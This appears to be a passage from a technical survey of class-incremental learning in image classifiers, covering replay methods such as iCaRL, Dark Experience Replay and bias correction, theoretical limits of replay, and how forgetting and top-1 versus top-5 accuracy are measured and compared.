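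Step 6 deals with output weights that no longer fit the features. iCaRL computes the class averages by running the exemplars through the current network, so the averages change whenever the features change. It also scales all feature vectors and averages to length 1, so a class can't be chosen merely because its average vector is longer.

### What each part of iCaRL contributed

Rebuffi and colleagues switched the parts off one at a time on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all tasks.

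| Method | 2 classes per task | 10 classes per task | 50 classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Replay and distillation, network's own outputs classify | 36.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 |
| Replay and nearest average, no distillation | 57.6 | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Replay only, network's own outputs classify | 57.0 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
| Distillation only, no exemplars | 11.7 | 44.4 | 64.5 |

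Exemplars help most when each task has few classes. With two classes per task, adding exemplars to distillation raises accuracy from 11.7% to 36.6%, but with 50 classes per task, the gain is less than four points.

The drop from 57.0% to 36.6% comes from combining distillation with classification by the network's outputs. Replay alone also classifies by the network's outputs, but it scores 57.0%, the same as the full method. With two classes per task there are 50 tasks, so the network copies its own earlier outputs 49 times, and each round passes on any bias in them. Classifying by nearest average bypasses the biased output layer. With only two tasks, the network copies its outputs just once, and adding distillation to replay raises the score from 61.5% to 68.2%.

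Computing class averages from a small number of exemplars barely reduced the accuracy of the nearest-average rule. When Rebuffi and colleagues recomputed each average from all the training images, which no real class-incremental method could do, accuracy with ten classes per task rose from 64.1% to 64.5%.

### Plain experience replay

The simplest replay method is usually called experience replay. In Chaudhry and colleagues' version, each training step combines a batch of new images with an equally large random batch from the buffer, makes one ordinary update on both, and may then store some of the new images. The method doesn't use distillation or the nearest-average rule.

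For that decision many programs use reservoir sampling. The first |*M*| images fill the buffer. After that, the *n*th image enters with probability |*M*|/*n* and overwrites a randomly chosen slot. Every image seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose that each of the first *n* − 1 images is there with probability |*M*|/(*n* − 1). The *n*th image overwrites any particular slot with probability 1/*n*, so an earlier image remains with probability

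$$\frac{|M|}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{|M|}{n}$$

The rule doesn't require knowing the stream's length or when tasks change. iCaRL doesn't require the length either, but it does require knowing when a new batch of classes arrives.

Buzzega and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. Fine-tuning ended at 19.6% accuracy, about what a network would score if it knew only the last task. Experience replay reached 44.8% with 200 stored images and 82.5% with 5,120, compared with 92.2% for joint training. On Tiny ImageNet, 200 stored images raised accuracy only from 7.9% to 8.5%. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so that buffer holds one image per class on average, and because reservoir sampling ignores class, about 37% of the classes would have no stored image.

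Training on the buffer directly works much better than using it as a constraint. A-GEM, which uses it as a constraint, computes the gradient *g* on the new batch and a reference gradient *g_ref* on a buffer batch. If *g*·*g_ref* is negative, the update would raise the loss on the stored images, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part of *g*. Otherwise it leaves *g* unchanged. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 images, A-GEM scored 20.0%, barely above fine-tuning. The constraint limits increases in the loss on the stored images but never trains the network to reduce it, and Chaudhry and colleagues accordingly describe such methods as underfitting.

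### Storing the network's outputs with the images

Dark Experience Replay, the method of Buzzega and colleagues, stores each image together with the vector *z* of class scores that the network gave it at the time. The buffer term then penalises departures from those scores, where *s*(*x*) is the current score vector:

$$\alpha\, \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(x,z)\in M} \left\| z - s(x) \right\|^2$$

Dark Experience Replay and iCaRL both use distillation, but iCaRL records its targets from one network at the end of each task, whereas Dark Experience Replay keeps the scores the network produced when each image entered the buffer, even if that was halfway through training. Some of those scores are poor, for instance those recorded just after a new task begins, so a second version, DER++, adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true labels of stored images.

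| Method, CIFAR-10 in five tasks | 200 images | 500 images | 5,120 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Stored scores add 17 points with the smallest buffer and about one point with the largest. A label only identifies a photo as a maple, while ten scores also show how similar it is to each of the other classes, and this extra information helps most when images are scarce. Buzzega and colleagues tested this explanation by training new networks from scratch on the final buffers alone. Buffers with stored scores produced more accurate networks, particularly when the buffers were small.

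iCaRL gains little from more memory here, in line with the earlier finding that a few exemplars are enough to estimate a class average. Its feature training also uses copied outputs in place of the old classes' labels, which may limit what it can learn from a large buffer.

### Correcting the bias towards new classes

In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) counted the errors a model still makes when trained with replay. They trained on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes each, with 2,000 exemplars, then tested on 8,000 images of old classes and 2,000 of new ones.

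| Training | Old images labelled as new classes | Old images labelled as the wrong old class | New images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 4,027 | 1,333 | 314 |
| Replay and distillation | 4,314 | 1,012 | 383 |

Distillation reduced confusion among the old classes but made the bias towards new ones slightly worse, because the distillation loss computes its softmax over the old classes only. If the network gives every new class a very high score, the proportions among the old classes don't change and the loss stays low. Overall accuracy was about 43% with or without distillation.

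Since the bias sits largely in the output layer, it can be reduced after training with very few adjustable numbers, which avoids putting more weight on the same few images. The method of Zhao and colleagues, called weight aligning, multiplies the new classes' weight vectors by

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{average length of the new classes' weight vectors}}$$

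New classes tend to have longer vectors and so higher scores, and γ makes the average lengths equal. This correction raised final accuracy from 42.9% to 59.2%, compared with 70.1% for joint training. Without distillation, the same correction reached only 50.8%. Distillation had preserved distinctions among old classes, but the inflated scores of the new classes had hidden them.

BiC (bias correction) learns the adjustment from data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, set aside a tenth of the exemplars and an equal number of images per new class. After the main training, they froze the network and used these held-out images to fit two numbers, *a* and *c*. They then replaced each new class's score *s_k* with *a s_k* + *c*. On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, this raised final accuracy from 40.3% to 56.7%. Retraining the entire output layer on all the old data gave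 60.9%, so BiC achieved about four-fifths of the gain possible from correcting that layer.

*Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2019) introduced LUCIR, which changes how the network is trained. LUCIR scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the class's weight vector and the features, multiplied by a learned factor shared by all classes, so the length of the weight vector doesn't affect the score. It also penalises changes in the direction of the features and requires each exemplar's true class to score higher than the most similar new classes by a margin. In a test that started with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest in ten steps, LUCIR reduced classification error by more than 6% compared with earlier methods.

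Zhao and colleagues also tried forcing all weight vectors to equal length during training, which ended at only 46.0%. They argue that constraining the output layer pushes the bias into the features, where it is harder to correct. This result is not strong evidence against LUCIR, which also normalises the features and adds a loss to keep them stable.

All these results come from tasks of equal size. When only a few classes arrive, the average length of their weight vectors is a noisy estimate, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of new classes, which makes γ noisy too. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which studies tasks of varying size, therefore moves the new weights only part of the way to full alignment.

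### Storing features or generating images

Another way to ease the shortage is to fit more examples into the same memory. Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019), in *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, store compressed features from the middle of the network. Rebuffi and colleagues had advised against storing features because they go out of date when the network changes. REMIND avoids this by training the whole network on an initial set of classes (100 for ImageNet) and then freezing all but the last few layers.

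The frozen layers turn an image into a grid of feature vectors. REMIND cuts each vector into 32 pieces and replaces every piece with the number of the closest entry in a list of 256 typical pieces, so each position in the grid takes up 32 bytes. During replay, the program looks up the pieces, reassembles approximate features and feeds them to the layers that are still learning. Over a million ImageNet examples, most of the training set, fit in the space that iCaRL uses for 20,000 photos.

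Hayes and colleagues trained REMIND on ImageNet one image at a time, in a single pass over the data. Its average top-5 accuracy was 21.9 points above that of the best competing method under the same restriction, and only 1.9 points below that of the best method that could pass over each task repeatedly. Evidence that early layers barely change during later tasks helps explain why freezing them reduces accuracy so little, but the approach depends on the first classes being varied enough to produce generally useful features.

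In generative replay, a second network learns to produce images of the old classes, and the classifier trains on those instead of stored examples. The generator also has to learn one task after another, so it can forget too. In 2019 Wu and colleagues judged that such methods struggled with complex objects and scenes. Image generators have improved greatly since then, but one pretrained on a large photo collection would bring in knowledge of the old classes from outside the memory limit. In language models, the network being trained can serve as its own generator. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that self-generated replay data eliminated forgetting in a toy experiment.

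### Which images to store and replay

Herding was designed for a classifier that uses class averages. It has only a small advantage over picking exemplars at random in methods that classify with the output layer. Wu and colleagues measured 56.7% accuracy with herding and 55.6% with random selection, and Zhao and colleagues also found only a slight difference on ImageNet-100.

More elaborate selection can do worse. To make the buffer diverse, a method called GSS chooses images whose gradients differ as much as possible. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Buzzega and colleagues, it scored 39.1% with a buffer of 200 images and 67.3% with 5,120, below plain reservoir sampling at both sizes.

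Keeping some images from every class clearly matters. With one slot per class on CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues found reservoir sampling 3.5 points worse than a scheme that picks images near cluster centres within each class. Three schemes that guarantee each class its share of the buffer came within half a point of one another, including one that keeps the most recent images. With larger buffers, reservoir sampling did best. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and switching to guaranteed slots when a class has few stored images left.

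How to draw from the buffer during training is a separate choice. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025) treats using the buffer effectively as crucial, along with constructing it. Most methods draw uniformly, which has the advantage that the batches on average reproduce the buffer term of the replay loss. There is good reason to doubt that this is optimal, because a memorised photo contributes almost no gradient and, as Tamajo and colleagues found, some old classes are forgotten much more than others under replay. Drawing more often from the classes most at risk of being forgotten would direct training to where it is needed, but it would also repeat the same few photos even more, and predicting which classes are at risk has proved difficult.

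### What theory says about the limits of replay

The 2025 paper on information-theoretic bounds cites earlier work showing that an algorithm that optimally avoids forgetting must in general solve NP-hard problems, for which no fast general method is known, and needs perfect memory of the past. These results describe the worst case, and two papers from 2026 study specific models.

Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, prove that a network can forget even when it replays all old data. In their model, each input has a patch that carries the task's signal and a patch of random noise. A two-layer network learns a series of two-class tasks. It can fit its training data either by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in individual examples, and only the signal helps on new examples. For task *k*, after *m* tasks, the outcome depends on a ratio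 of the form

$$\frac{\sum_{p=1}^{m} \alpha_p^3\, A_{p,k}}{(\sigma\sqrt{d})^3}$$

Here α_p is the signal strength of task *p*, *A_{p,k}* is the similarity between the signals of tasks *p* and *k*, σ is the noise level and *d* is the input dimension. If the ratio is large enough, the network retains task *k*, and it can even master a task it initially failed to learn. If the ratio is too small, accuracy on new examples of task *k* can fall to chance despite full replay. Related tasks with strong signals therefore help keep one another from being forgotten. Because signal strength is cubed, doubling it multiplies a task's contribution by eight.

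This forgetting has a different cause from the collapse under fine-tuning. All the old data are present, but they are too noisy for the network to learn what generalises, and joint training might do poorly on them too. The theorem also assumes an unlimited buffer and only two classes per task. For ordinary benchmarks with small buffers, it mainly shows that storing examples doesn't guarantee that the network retains what it was meant to learn from them.

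He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, ask whether more replay is always better. They study linear regression with *n* new samples, *s* stored ones and *p* parameters, where each task *i* has its own true weights *w_i*. One of their conclusions is that replay stops affecting memory once there are more samples than parameters. For two tasks, they give the increase in error on the first as

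$$\left\| w_2 - w_1 \right\|^2$$

which doesn't depend on *s*. This is hard to accept. With plentiful data and no noise, least squares on a mixture of both tasks gives weights of about (*n w*₂ + *s w*₁)/(*n* + *s*), so the increase should be about (*n*/(*n* + *s*))²‖*w*₂ − *w*₁‖². With as many stored samples as new ones, that is a quarter of the stated value. Their formula is the one that would hold if the stored samples followed the new task's rule, and their expression for the case with more parameters than samples fits the same assumption. The derivation therefore says little about replay of real old data.

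In neural network experiments by He and colleagues on CIFAR-100, increasing the number of exemplars from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered accuracy on the newest task for five of seven methods. For iCaRL, it fell from 84.6% to 80.2%. Some of this loss probably comes from removing recency bias, which inflates accuracy on the newest classes. They also found that error on old tasks first fell and then rose as the buffer grew, but this effect was strongest when tasks shared classes, which class-incremental learning rules out. In the CIFAR-10 results of Buzzega and colleagues, where no classes recur, accuracy over all classes kept rising with buffer size for both experience replay and Dark Experience Replay.

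## How is forgetting turned into a number?

Most of the replay results so far are single percentages, each summarising a series of tests. Papers summarise the series in different ways, and the choice can change which of two methods looks better.

### The iCaRL protocol

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed a way to evaluate class-incremental methods when they introduced iCaRL, because researchers had not agreed on one. As in the CIFAR-100 example described earlier, they test the model after every task on all the classes seen so far. They use the same random class order for every method and plot accuracy against the number of classes. To summarize the resulting curve in a single number, they take the mean of its points and call it average incremental accuracy.

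Because CIFAR-100 is small, they ran the whole procedure ten times with different class orders and reported means and standard deviations. On ImageNet they used top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes.

The protocol reuses the first task's test images at every later stage. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that this can't cause overfitting, because the algorithm never receives the test results. That is true of the algorithm, but a researcher who adjusts the method's settings after seeing the curve can still overfit to it.

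Average incremental accuracy also includes the result after the first task, when there is nothing to forget yet. In a run by Zhou and colleagues on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, iCaRL's accuracy fell from 90.8% on the first ten classes to 49.5% on all 100. Leaving out the first result would lower its average by almost three points.

### The accuracy matrix

An accuracy curve over all classes doesn't show which tasks the network has forgotten, so Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test each task separately after every stage and arrange the results in a matrix. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the accuracy on the test images of task *j* after training on task *i*. Each row contains the accuracies on all tasks after one stage, each column contains the accuracies on one task after every stage, and the diagonal contains the accuracy on each task just after the network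 has learned it. In class-incremental learning, the network chooses among all classes seen up to task *i*, even though the test images come only from task *j*.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also use the entries above the diagonal, for tasks the network hasn't trained on yet, to measure what they call forward transfer. Their networks received the task's identity along with each image. A class-incremental network normally has no output for a future class, so those entries are all zero and don't provide a useful measure of forward transfer.

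With *T* tasks of equal size, the two usual accuracy scores are

$$A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} a(i,j), \qquad \text{last accuracy} = A_T, \qquad \text{average incremental accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_i$$

If the tasks differ in size, the mean accuracy over tasks no longer equals the accuracy over all classes. Suppose a network scores 80% on a first task of 50 classes and 30% on each of ten later tasks of five classes. The plain mean over the 11 tasks is 34.5%, but the network gets 55% of all test images right. Masana and colleagues avoid this by weighting each task by its number of classes.

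Each entry in the matrix is an average over the classes in a task, so neither the matrix nor any score computed from it shows how accuracy varies between those classes. *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (2024) reports that accuracy can differ greatly between old classes that arrived together.

### Forgetting and backward transfer

The standard forgetting measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It takes the best accuracy the network ever had on an old task before the final stage, subtracts the accuracy it has at the end, and averages over the old tasks. Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, starts from the accuracy just after the task was learned and has the opposite sign:

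$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{j\le i<T} a(i,j) - a(T,j)\Big), \qquad \text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(a(T,j) - a(j,j)\Big)$$

Forgetting (*F*) and backward transfer (BWT) both leave out the last task, which the network has had no chance to forget. They differ in size only if accuracy on a task later rises above its initial value. Otherwise, *F* = −BWT. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy goes 70%, 80%, 60%, 50% over four stages. Forgetting is 30 points, measured from the peak of 80%, while backward transfer is −20 points, measured from the initial 70%.

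Forgetting can be negative under this definition, when a network ends up better on old tasks than it ever was before. Some papers define forgetting in a way that prevents this. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026), for example, includes the final accuracy when taking the maximum, so the result can't fall below zero.

### Two methods that end at the same accuracy

Consider two invented methods on three tasks of equal size. The table gives their accuracy matrices in percent.

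| After training on | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, task 3 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | | | 70 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 85 | | 65 | 62 | |
| Task 3 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 57 |

The last row of each matrix adds up to 175, so both methods have a last accuracy of 175/3 = 58.3%. Method A's accuracy over the three stages is 90, 72.5 and 58.3, and Method B's is 70, 63.5 and 58.3. Their average incremental accuracies are therefore

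$$\frac{90+72.5+58.3}{3} = 73.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{70+63.5+58.3}{3} = 63.9$$

For forgetting, the differences between the best earlier accuracy and the final one give

$$\frac{(90-40)+(85-55)}{2} = 40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(70-60)+(62-58)}{2} = 7$$

Backward transfer is −40 for A and −7 for B, since no accuracy rises after its first measurement.

A and B have the same last accuracy, but A's average incremental accuracy is almost ten points higher and B's forgetting is 33 points lower. A is the better choice for a user who needs the classifier throughout training, because it is more accurate at both earlier stages and equally accurate at the end. B is the better choice for someone who cares about the oldest classes, because its accuracy on them is 60%, compared with 40% for A. B also looks safer if more tasks are coming, because A's accuracy is falling much faster.

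A third quantity explains the draw. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, as its measure of plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. It follows from the definitions that

$$\text{last accuracy} = \text{learning accuracy} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

Method A learns its tasks to an average accuracy of 85%, then loses two-thirds of 40 points, or 26.7 points. Method B reaches only 63% and loses two-thirds of 7 points, or 4.7 points. Both end with an average accuracy of 58.3%. B forgets less partly because it learned less, and a network that learned nothing would have a perfect forgetting score of zero.

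One could instead divide each drop by the best earlier accuracy, as *From Generic to Dedicated* does. Method A then loses 56% of its accuracy on the first task and 35% on the second, while B loses 14% and 6%. This is fairer to a method that starts high, but B still looks far better, and its weak learning still doesn't show. (The name for this ratio is "relative forgetting", the same as for Hess and colleagues' measure, which divides by what a probe gained from learning the task.)

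### The same trade-off in real results

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, rotated by a different angle in each task. With one pass over each task's data, a network without protection against forgetting ended at 53% accuracy with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes, it ended at 43% with −40 points. By the identity above, its learning accuracy was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The network forgot more after longer training partly because it had learned more, but its final accuracy was lower, so the extra forgetting outweighed the extra learning.

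They also trained a separate small network for each task. Backward transfer was exactly zero because training on later tasks did not change the earlier networks, but average accuracy after one pass was only 56%. Their own method, GEM, the predecessor of A-GEM, reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points.

To catch methods that avoid forgetting by learning little, Chaudhry and colleagues pair their forgetting measure with intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. For task *k* it is

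$$I_k = a^*_k - a(k,k)$$

where *a*\*_k is the accuracy on task *k* of a reference network that trained jointly on tasks 1 to *k*. Zhou and colleagues computed all four scores on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. The first two columns are percentages and the others percentage points.

| Method | Last accuracy | Average incremental accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
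| Fine-tuning | 9.1 | 26.3 | 88.3 | −11.1 |
| iCaRL | 49.5 | 64.4 | 33.5 | −2.1 |
| BiC | 50.8 | 65.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

BiC and iCaRL are about equally accurate, but BiC has half the forgetting. BiC scales down the scores of new classes, which makes it less accurate on them. The effect was extreme on ImageNet-100 with half the classes in the first task and ten in each later one. BiC's forgetting was −4.5 points and its intransigence was 57.5, so it did very poorly on new classes when they arrived. Its final accuracy was 49.9%, below iCaRL's 53.7%, even though iCaRL had almost 30 points of forgetting.

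Intransigence can also mislead. Fine-tuning has the most negative value in the table, probably because of recency bias. A network that only ever predicts the ten newest classes can classify images of those classes more easily than a joint network, which also considers all the old ones. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that earlier tasks helped the network learn the new one, but that explanation is less likely here.

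### When a harder test looks like forgetting

Masana and colleagues chose not to use forgetting as their main measure because, in class-incremental learning, it includes the fall in accuracy that comes from classification getting harder with every task. Researchers developed the measure for networks that are told which task an image belongs to. Those networks choose among the same classes for an old image at every stage, whereas in class-incremental learning each new task adds classes to choose from.

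The effect is probably large. Zhou and colleagues' network got 90.8% right on its first ten classes, while Rebuffi and colleagues' jointly trained network, also with 32 layers, got 68.6% right on all 100. Their training settings differed, but the results suggest that roughly 20 percentage points of a first task's "forgetting" could remain even if the network kept all its data.

*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* (2021) proposes a remedy, cumulative accuracy. To measure how well a network has retained the first two tasks, the researcher tests it on the 20 classes of those tasks together and ignores its outputs for later classes. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (2023) uses the same restriction. The test has the same 20 possible answers after task 2 and after task 10, so any fall in accuracy reflects a change in the network.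 Cumulative forgetting is the drop from the best earlier value, as before.

Ignoring the later classes also hides recency bias. A network that labels every car as a truck could still have perfect cumulative accuracy on the first task if its car score for those images is higher than its aeroplane score. Cumulative forgetting is therefore a good measure of whether the network can still tell old classes apart, but not of how it would perform in use.

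### One name for several averages

"Average accuracy" is easy to misread because papers use it for different quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, Chaudhry and colleagues, and Masana and colleagues use it for *A_i*, the mean accuracy over tasks at one point in training. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that other papers call the value at the end of training "last accuracy". Zhou and colleagues use "average accuracy" for the mean of *A_i* over all stages, also called average incremental accuracy. *Little by Little* (2025) does the same and lists "Average" and "Last" as separate scores. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* (2021) uses the mean of all the matrix entries on and below the diagonal.

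Method A's "average accuracy" is thus 58.3%, 73.6% or 68.3%, depending on the paper. A reader who compares one method's last accuracy with another's average incremental accuracy could easily find a 15-point gap between two identical results, as iCaRL's two scores in the table above show.

"Average anytime accuracy" has the same problem. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, it is the mean accuracy over tests run after every small training batch, so it also reflects temporary drops within a task. *From Generic to Dedicated* gives nearly the same name to ordinary average incremental accuracy, the mean over one test per task, so readers can reliably tell which measure is meant only by checking the formula.

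### How the split changes the score

The number of tasks sets how well a method can score without remembering anything. A network that reaches accuracy *a* on each new task but knows only the newest one scores *a*/*i* after task *i*, as the fine-tuning results showed, so

$$\text{last accuracy} = \frac{a}{T}, \qquad \text{average incremental accuracy} = \frac{a}{T}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}\right)$$

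The average is 0.18*a* for 20 tasks, 0.29*a* for ten and 0.75*a* for two. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit this well. Accuracy on new tasks was about 97% with 20 tasks and 90% with ten, which predicts averages of 17% and 26%. They measured 17.6% and 26.3%. With two tasks of 50 classes, a network that reached 76.5% on each, as theirs did on the first 50 classes, would average 57% even though it had forgotten half of what it had learned.

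Different splits also favor different methods. The two common types either divide the classes equally among tasks or put half of them in the first task and divide the rest among smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues ran the same methods on four splits of CIFAR-100, with a buffer of 2,000 images and the same class order throughout. One of these methods, PODNet, uses distillation to keep the network's features close to their earlier values. The table gives last accuracy in percent.

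| Split | Plain replay | iCaRL | BiC | PODNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks of 5 | 38.7 | 45.1 | 43.1 | 28.0 |
| 10 tasks of 10 | 41.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 36.8 |
| 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | 41.3 | 52.0 | 49.2 | 55.2 |
| 50 classes, then 2 tasks of 25 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 59.8 | 59.1 |

PODNet does worse than plain replay when every task has the same number of classes, but it overtakes iCaRL when the first task contains half the classes. Features learned from 50 classes are worth preserving because they already serve half of the final test and probably transfer well to the rest. Features learned from five or ten classes are too narrow, and a method that preserves them has trouble learning what later classes need. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that a large first task puts more weight on stability.

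The same caution applies to LUCIR, whose improvement over earlier methods was measured in a test that began with half the classes. *Class-incremental Learning with Rectified Feature-Graph Preservation* (2020) found that LUCIR forgot a lot when the first task was small. That paper proposes a rival method, but its result agrees with the pattern for PODNet.

Many short tasks are harder than a few long ones. Every method in the table does worse with 20 tasks than with ten, although the final test is the same. With each additional task, old classes again depend on a few stored images, and errors in copied outputs can build up. BiC is more sensitive to the number of tasks than iCaRL. It beats iCaRL with ten equal tasks but trails it with 20, and the same reversal occurs between the two splits that begin with 50 classes. Some of these gaps are only one or two points, which is too small to trust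 from a single class order, but PODNet's 16-point swing relative to iCaRL is large enough.

Last accuracy can be compared across splits because it always refers to the same 100 classes, but average incremental accuracy can't. For iCaRL, replacing ten tasks of 10 classes with a split whose first task has 50 classes raises last accuracy from 49.5% to 52.0% but lowers average incremental accuracy from 64.4% to 61.4%. The average drops because the ten-task run includes easy tests on 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes, which the other split skips. Averaged over only the tests on 50 or more classes, the ten-task run scores 55.8%, below the other split's 61.4%.

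### Dividing by joint training

Raw accuracy also depends on dataset difficulty and network quality. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) tries to remove both effects by dividing by the accuracy of a jointly trained network. Its main score, Ω_all, is the accuracy on all classes seen so far divided by the joint network's accuracy on the first task, averaged over measurements taken after each new task. A score of 1 is meant to indicate ideal performance.

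A fixed divisor doesn't allow for the growing number of classes. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* instead divides by the joint network's accuracy at the same stage. Applied to the classes seen so far, this gives

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{A_i}{A_i^{\text{joint}}}$$

Suppose joint training reaches 90% on the first ten classes and 70% on all 100. A class-incremental method that matched it at the end would score 70/70 = 1 for the last stage by this formula, but 70/90 = 0.78 with the fixed divisor. Dividing stage by stage also makes results from different class orders easier to compare, since an order that puts difficult classes first lowers both the numerator and the denominator. However, it requires a joint training run at every stage. Masana and colleagues do these runs for their upper reference, starting each one from the previous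 stage's network.

The ratio is less informative when the joint network is poor. On CIFAR-100, a last accuracy of 45% gives a ratio of 0.90 with the joint network of van de Ven and colleagues, but only 0.66 with the deeper one of Rebuffi and colleagues. The ratio is meaningless when the joint network does no better than guessing. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) describes such networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Small differences in the initial weights were then enough for a sequentially trained network to exceed the joint accuracy, which is supposed to be its upper limit.

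## What do top-1 and top-5 accuracy each show?

Top-1 accuracy, the ordinary measure, counts only the network's highest-scoring class, while top-5 accuracy accepts the correct class anywhere among the five highest. More generally, let *r*(*x*) be the position of the correct class when the network ranks all the classes seen so far by score. Over *N* test images,

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{x : r(x) \le k\}$$

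Top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy. On ImageNet the two often differ by more than 20 points for the same network.

### Why ImageNet allowed five guesses

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge labelled only one object category per image, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a photo labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The image alone doesn't show which of the two was labelled, so the organisers allowed each program up to five guesses per image, with no penalty for the extra guesses. At first they also computed top-1 error and a third measure, which penalised mistaking a dog for a ship more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only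 top-5 error.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that missing labels explain up to 60% of models' top-1 errors. Top-5 accuracy is a crude remedy for this problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reasons that a measure that properly allowed for images with several objects should give about the same accuracy as top-1 does on single-object images, not a much higher one. Top-5 also counts some predictions as correct despite errors unrelated to extra objects, such as ranking four wrong dog breeds above the right one.

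### How the convention spread

Rebuffi and colleagues reported top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100 and top-5 on ImageNet for iCaRL, and this became a convention. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (2018) followed their protocol so that its results would be comparable, and Zhao and colleagues used the same two measures in 2019. *Memory-Efficient Incremental Learning Through Feature Adaptation* (2020) needed only one line of its experimental setup to state the division. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) made top-5 its main measure on every dataset, including CIFAR-100.

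The convention of reporting top-1 accuracy on CIFAR-100 and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet-100 makes results on the two datasets look more different than they are. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* reports averages of 63.6% on CIFAR-100 and 90.4% on ImageNet-100, both with ten tasks of ten classes. ImageNet-100 has larger images and more of them, but much of the 27-point difference probably comes from using different measures.

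### Chance and the ceiling

A network that guesses at random among *t* classes has a top-1 accuracy of 1/*t* and a top-5 accuracy of 5/*t*, or 100% if there are five classes or fewer. With 100 classes in tasks of ten, top-5 chance starts at 50% and falls to 5%. Its average over the ten tests is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{5}{10\,i} = 14.6\%$$

compared with 2.9% for top-1. Smaller tasks raise it further. If the 100 classes arrive five at a time, even an untrained network scores 100% on the first test, and the average top-5 chance is 18%. On ImageNet-1000 in ten tasks of 100 classes, it is only 1.5%, which hardly matters.

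Early tests therefore inflate average incremental top-5 accuracy on the 100-class datasets. Almost any trained network will score close to 100% on the first ten classes, which raises every method's average without helping to distinguish the methods. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* and Zhao and colleagues leave the first test out of their averages, which lowers the average score for random guessing from 14.6% to 10.7%.

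This difference in averaging can distort comparisons between papers. In *DER* (unrelated to Dark Experience Replay, also abbreviated DER), Yan, Xie and He (2021) introduced a method that freezes the old features and adds a new feature extractor for every task. They report an average top-5 accuracy of 92.8% on ImageNet-100 for a pruned version of their network, compared with 91.0% for weight aligning, Zhao and colleagues' method. Their average includes every test, but the figure for weight aligning appears to come from Zhao and colleagues, who omit the first test. If weight aligning scored 99% on that test, including it would raise its average to 91.8% and cut the lead from 1.8 points to 1.0.

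High top-5 scores can also make forgetting look almost solved. In *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, BiC averages 88.8% top-5 accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 stored images, only 2.4 points below joint training. Yan and colleagues used the same type of network and stored twice as many images, but BiC's top-1 accuracy averaged 68.8%, which is 11.6 points below joint training.

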